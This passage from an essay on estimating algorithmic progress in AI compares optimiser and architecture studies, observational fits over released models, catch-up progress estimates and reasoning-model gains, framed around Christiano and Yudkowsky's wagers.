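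With these rules, Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Qiu and colleagues kept the learning rate and weight decay constant, the advantage quickly disappeared. Even reducing both settings in proportion to width, a rule that works well for AdamW, left Muon less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size.

Wen and colleagues had also used a fitted rule to adjust their settings at 1.2 billion parameters, but they checked it with a full search only for AdamW, so Qiu and colleagues' explanation remains possible. Qiu and colleagues checked all four optimisers on larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and neither change improved the results. Their case seems stronger for models of about a billion parameters, although the two groups also used different data and batch sizes.

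Researchers dispute whether the new optimisers give a 1.1-fold or 1.4-fold gain, but both figures are far short of fourfold, despite the work people have put into improving on AdamW. Christiano predicted this for clever innovations in a crowded field. Optimisers are only one kind of innovation, however, and these results are weak evidence about whether someone will find another architecture as useful as the transformer.

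### When a retuned method stops being the old one

In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM that lost to the transformer used AdamW, a cosine learning-rate schedule, no dropout, and a tokenizer and dataset from after the transformer appeared. Nobody would have trained an LSTM this way in 2016, when the best ones mostly used simpler optimisers. Gundlach and colleagues kept the standard recurrent layer and excluded later variants, including the xLSTM of 2024.

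Their comparison measures how much the transformer architecture helps when everything around it is up to date. A forecaster who wants to know how much better language models became between 2016 and 2023 should instead use the original recipe, with its dropout and older optimiser, and would get a larger number. Testing whether the transformer was necessary would mean letting researchers keep improving the LSTM, which would make the number smaller. Christiano raised something like this last question when he objected that nobody can observe a world without transformers.

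The xLSTM, which one of the LSTM's inventors helped design, shows how far such improvement can go. It still uses gates to control what the network remembers, but part of it trains in parallel, with a memory matrix that works much like linear attention. If it matched the transformer, Christiano could say that recurrent networks had only needed adjustments, and Branwen could say that researchers had repaired them with ideas learned from transformers. Hybrids pose the same difficulty for the wager between Frankle and Rush. Smith and colleagues' convolutional networks are a milder case, because they belonged to a family that researchers designed after the first vision transformers.

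Hernandez and Brown's rule permits tuning but nothing clever. Removing dropout counts as tuning because anyone in 2016 could have tried it, but replacing the recurrent layer doesn't. Qiu and colleagues' scaling rules are harder to classify because they change only the values of existing settings, but people had to derive them mathematically. Muon loses most of its advantage without these rules, so one could credit the 1.4 to Muon alone or partly to the theory that made it work at scale. Qiu and colleagues also use a well-chosen scaling rule for AdamW, so the theory doesn't give Muon an unfair advantage in their comparison, but it would if the baseline were AdamW with its old settings.

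An old method's results also depend on how much effort has gone into tuning it. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers. They accept that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's curve, but warn that this becomes impractical for large models. Researchers also long thought SGD much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that made the difference very small. Gundlach and colleagues used those settings and still measured a factor of 1.67 between the two, so published settings may not close the gap in another laboratory.

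### From small runs to frontier budgets

Small experiments can predict large ones only if the curves keep their shape. Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and training text shows how this can fail. Their trends covered many orders of magnitude and fit very well, but the rule still led to models that were far too large for the amount of text, because errors that hardly mattered at small sizes changed the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues extend their own curves by a factor of about 65,000, from roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to the budgets of 2023.

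Small errors in loss can hide a gain as modest as Muon's or create a false one. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2 per cent change in loss can shift the inferred compute by about 40 per cent, as much as the advantage they measured. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss varied by about 0.02 between runs that differed only in their random starting point. At a loss of 3, that variation would shift the inferred compute by about 13 per cent.

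Exponents may differ less between architectures than Gundlach and colleagues found. They cite earlier studies in which changing the architecture or optimiser hardly affected the exponent, as well as the speech study, in which transformers had the steeper curve. Early research on large language models couldn't show whether architecture affects the exponent because, as *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) notes, each study used the same transformer implementation throughout. That paper therefore compares transformer variants on the same software and hardware.

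Researchers have extrapolated differently from similar experiments on optimisers. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of text. Qiu and colleagues see no sign that Muon's advantage declines up to 1.4 billion parameters. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, so the method works at that scale. But Kimi K2's success doesn't show how AdamW would have done on the same budget, and developers have little reason to pay for a second run to find out.

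Gundlach and colleagues point out that small experiments can fail to reveal the value of scale-dependent methods, so the published record may also contain too few of them. Forethought treats the importance of scale-dependent algorithms as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to how much algorithms will improve.

Confidence in the projected LSTM gap depends mostly on the accuracy of the difference between the two exponents, 0.093 and 0.067. The statistical error is at most 0.001 for either exponent, but it doesn't include the effects of imperfect tuning or a different dataset. Gundlach and colleagues therefore varied the difference by 25 per cent in each direction while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data. The total gain at 2023 budgets then ranged from 485 to 35,860.

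If the other contributions stay the same, even the lowest of these totals leaves a factor of about 50 for the change from LSTM to transformer, so the transformer would still win a tenfold bet at that scale. To reverse the result, someone would have to find an LSTM recipe whose loss falls considerably faster with compute than any Gundlach and colleagues tried, and show that it keeps doing so in models much larger than 20 million parameters.

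## Estimates from the record of released models

Retraining lets researchers compare two methods fairly, but only at budgets they can afford. Laboratories have trained hundreds of much larger models and published scores for many of them. Nobody trained these models to be compared, and they differ in size, data and date at once. A statistician can still fit a formula that relates performance to compute, data and date, then attribute the improvement over time that compute and data don't explain to algorithms. That remainder also includes the effects of everything else that changed over time, such as cleaner training text.

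An early and much-cited estimate combined retraining with the record of released models. Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular open-source image classifiers and found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* converts this to a halving about every 16 months, or a factor of 1.7 a year, but objects that the rate depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. Fitting a curve to many models avoids choosing a single target but requires assuming the curve's shape.

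### A yearly rate from 231 language models

For their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and could use 231 of them. For each they needed the publication date, the number of parameters N, the amount of training text D, and the loss on one of three standard collections of text. They took the usual formula for loss and let both N and D count for more as the years passed:

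L = E + P/N_eff^α + Q/D_eff^β

N_eff = N · e^(n(Y − Y₀)), and D_eff = D · e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication year, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are rates of progress. Under this formula, a newer model performs as if it had more parameters and more text than it does. Effective compute is proportional to the product of these effective amounts of parameters and text, so it grows at rate n + d and doubles every 0.69/(n + d) years. The published estimates imply that n is about 0.06 and d about 0.9, which gives a doubling time of just under nine months.

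Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (median), with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three. Almost all of this progress appears as better use of data rather than of parameters, but that split is unreliable. Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters, while the total stayed much more stable. The formula also cannot separate the effect of better text from that of algorithms that learn more from the same text.

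Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time did almost as well as their chosen version, which holds the exponents constant. So the data don't show whether new methods give the same advantage at every scale or one that grows with scale.

They also divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. From a 2018 transformer to GPT-3, larger models and more text account for 93 per cent of the improvement and algorithms for 7 per cent. If the starting point is a 2012 recurrent network, algorithms account for 19 per cent. The well-known 22,000-fold total gain is an extrapolation of the yearly rate from 2014 to 2023, and no models in the dataset show even a 10,000-fold gain.

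The effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate because both improved together. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines one resulting bias. If the companies with the most data also have the best algorithms, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. But in experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed, loss falls much faster with data than Ho and colleagues' exponent of about 0.04 implies. This suggests that the exponent is too low, in which case the formula attributes too much of the improvement to the date and overestimates algorithmic progress.

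Whitfill's first rough estimate is that progress could really be only a ninth as fast, so the compute needed for a given loss would halve about every six years. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, has called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". The study contains a partial defence. About 80 per cent of its models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of that range, the curves from two earlier scaling studies have similar slopes, although their exponents are very different. If the low exponent partly reflects this range, a ninefold correction is too large.

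### What the same study says about the transformer

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much compute the transformer saves. They multiplied the predicted loss by a constant below one for the 103 transformers in their data and left it unchanged for the other 127 models, mostly recurrent networks. The best-fitting constant lowered the predicted loss by 4.6 per cent. Because loss falls slowly with compute in their fit, an older architecture would need 7.2 times as much compute to achieve the same reduction (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7).

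Gundlach and colleagues, however, cite this study for a gain of 60 times. That figure probably comes from a result by Hernandez and Brown, mentioned in both versions of the study, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. It doesn't come from a later revision, since Ho and colleagues raised their estimate only to 9.6 in the version published at the NeurIPS conference, with a 90 per cent interval from 4.3 to 34.5. (The conclusion of both versions gives a range of 3 to 46, which matches only the earlier interval.)

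The figure of 61 compares systems three years apart on one translation task, so it includes the effect of other improvements from those years. Ho and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the architecture by allowing for the date. Gundlach and colleagues project a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels. This is eight to eleven times as large as the estimates by Ho and colleagues, although Gundlach and colleagues describe it as slightly larger than earlier estimates.

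The projection could still be right. Ho and colleagues' formula gives the transformer the same percentage advantage in loss at every scale, so it would miss a steeper curve like the one Gundlach and colleagues found. Ho and colleagues also didn't control for the length of the passages the models read, and longer passages favour transformers. On their figures, the transformer would probably win a fourfold bet, but either side could win a tenfold bet.

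### Using benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia articles says little about whether a model can write software or solve a physics problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore used 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks. Benchmarks soon become too easy for new models, and few models have taken all the same ones. The researchers put everything on one scale with the formula

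score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Overlaps between the benchmarks that different models have taken let the computer estimate every capability and difficulty together. On the resulting scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

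To extract a rate of progress, they assumed that

capability = k · ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that differ only in compute. The researchers found enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

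This result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20. The statistical intervals across all three families run from 1 to 50. In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also lacked the data to test whether k had changed, as it would if newer methods made better use of large amounts of compute.

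On the central estimate, better algorithms and data would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with no extra compute. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year, so they account for more than half of the gain, a far larger share than in the 2024 study. But the two studies cover different years and measure performance differently. The newer one also counts some improvements that developers make after the main training run, which the older one excluded.

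### Catch-up progress

Aaron Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that some model has already achieved. This requires only release dates, scores and estimates of training compute. Progress at the frontier is the increase, due to better algorithms, in the best performance available from a given amount of compute. Measuring it requires knowing how older methods would have performed with more compute, which is also the difficulty in the AlphaFold bet.

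Scher took scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. At five-point intervals on the index, he listed each model that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Across these levels, the median fall in compute was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he judged to have the best data was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

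The slopes at individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3. About a week after its release, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute, and Scher agrees that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week. The method also selects the model that used the least compute at each level, so one underestimate of a model's compute can determine the trend. An early version of the analysis gave rates of around 200-fold because a couple of models had wrong entries in the database.

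A critic commented that Scher's result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which many people think used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Scher removed both models and still got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. The critic withdrew that claim and agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, but still thought Scher's estimates were too high because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks.

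Scher and the critic then each forecast the least compute that any model would need to score 65 by 29 September 2026. Scher's central forecast implied that this amount would fall 20-fold in a year, and the critic's implied a fall of about 13-fold. The critic's 80 per cent interval lay entirely inside Scher's, so few outcomes would have distinguished their views. Like Christiano and Yudkowsky, they disagreed more about the method than about the numbers.

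Catching up can be faster than moving the frontier for several reasons. The first developer to reach a level may have used far more compute than necessary, and its success shows others that the level is possible. Later developers can also train on text generated by the first model, or use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the first one's outputs. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for the smaller model, but it doesn't give anyone a way to train a better large model. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the performance of the language model BERT and took only 3 per cent of the compute to train. Because DistilBERT needed BERT as its teacher, training both took slightly more compute than training BERT alone.

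Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main 2025 estimate. Scher argues for including them, because future developers will have today's models to learn from. He seems right if the question is how soon many more people will be able to afford a capability. But in a bet about a new method, including distilled models would credit the method with compute used to train the teacher model. A bet on matching old results with a tenth of the compute would need a rule excluding distilled models, but developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

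In a 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho responded with a best guess of a tenfold fall a year (80 per cent interval 2 to 50), counting all training compute. He found this hard to reconcile with the visible changes in the models, because it implies a millionfold improvement over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs don't look that different. Better data and scale-dependent methods could explain much of the improvement, but he isn't convinced that they explain it all.

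| Source | Level of performance | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Index of ten benchmarks | 16-fold or 57-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| Epoch AI | Overall judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

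The ranges aren't comparable, since some are statistical intervals and Scher's is the spread between levels. Agreement between central estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known figures that imply halving times of six to eight months: Ho and colleagues' 2024 result for training compute, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the falling price of using models. The compute needed to train a model and the price of running it are different quantities, so similar figures for the two don't confirm each other.

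The yearly rate matters to a bettor whenever the baseline is out of date. In Yudkowsky's invented translation case, Christiano guessed that progress was one doubling a year, which reduced a twelvefold gain over a year-old baseline to sixfold. At 2.7-fold a year the gain would be about 4.4-fold, and at tenfold a year only 1.2-fold. So the same graph could be strong evidence of a clever idea or a sign of ordinary progress, depending on the rate.

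### Reasoning models and the factor of four

Reasoning models are a test of Christiano's fourfold threshold for a clever innovation. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024, after training it on examples of step-by-step reasoning and then using reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. This extra training probably added less than 20 per cent to the training compute.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely successor. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Across three science and mathematics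 benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

On these figures, Christiano should be surprised, especially since language models were by then a very crowded field. But o1 also uses much more inference compute than GPT-4o. Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of extra inference compute using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and found that the training and the extended thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold and the two factors are equal, each is about 3.2, so the training alone would fall just short of Christiano's four.

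Even that half includes some extra inference, because with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Turning it on multiplies the number of tokens by another 10 to 20. The philosopher Toby Ord sees reinforcement learning mainly as a way to make larger amounts of inference productive, which improves the answers but raises the cost of each use.

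Ord thinks one can't simply subtract the inference half, because the older model might have gained little from the same number of tokens. A fairer baseline would be GPT-4o with as much compute per answer as o1, used in the best way then known, for example by generating many answers and choosing the most common. Ho and Berg did not estimate this baseline.

The result also depends on the benchmark. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit in personal writing and editing. Mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training, benefited much more. The fitted curve may also understate the gain from reasoning, because later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the curve exaggerates what compute alone achieves.

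OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is close to a test of the older method with more compute, since it was not a reasoning model but probably used more training compute than o1. *Rosetta Stone*'s scale puts GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and o1, at its highest reasoning setting, at 2.28. With the average k of 0.168, the step from GPT-4o to o1 is equivalent to using about 21 times the compute, and the k values of the separate Llama families give estimates from 13 to 70 times. GPT-4.5 scored below o1, but OpenAI hasn't published either GPT model's compute, so nobody outside the company can say whether GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4o.

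Christiano could also question whether this was a single innovation. People already knew that models do better when they write out their steps, and o1 combined this with new training data and reinforcement learning. Public records of released models don't show how much work went into finding it, and his definition of an innovation depends on that.

### One large idea or many small ones

The 2024 formula represents progress as a smooth exponential, so a large idea that laboratories adopt over several years can look the same as a steady series of small ones. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one date. Ho and colleagues say their approach cannot give reliable figures for short periods or particular innovations, and they recommend experiments instead.

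The researchers tested for a single change in the rate of progress, trying each year from 2016 to 2020 as the turning point. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. For the other years, the rates before and after differed only slightly. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but warned that the test could miss a modest one. They also tried to measure progress without transformers. The central estimate was a halving every 8.8 months, close to the main result, but the interval was so wide that it included no progress at all.

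The transformer's estimated share of the algorithmic gain depends on whether its advantage is assumed to grow with compute. Ho and colleagues assume a constant percentage advantage and credit the transformer with about 20 per cent of the algorithmic gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues get 72 per cent by assuming that the advantage grows with compute. The lower figure would favour Christiano, but formulas with changing exponents fit the released models almost as well, so the record gives little reason to prefer it.

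Benchmark scores should show a sudden improvement more clearly, because they cover recent years in more detail. *Rosetta Stone* found that the leading models' rate of improvement almost doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The change came several months before o1, which makes reasoning models a less likely cause. The method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none. Even if the acceleration was real, larger budgets could have caused it, since these scores do not separate the effects of compute and algorithms.

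The yearly rates do limit how small the individual ideas can be. An idea worth four times the compute equals about 17 months of progress at the 2024 study's rate, but only about seven months at tenfold a year. If the tenfold rate is right and no single idea is worth more than four times the compute, developers must adopt at least two substantial improvements every year, or a larger number of small ones. Christiano's view allows for that many, especially if much of the work is improving data. Yudkowsky could reply that some of the yearly total comes from running one earlier idea, such as the transformer, at larger scales.
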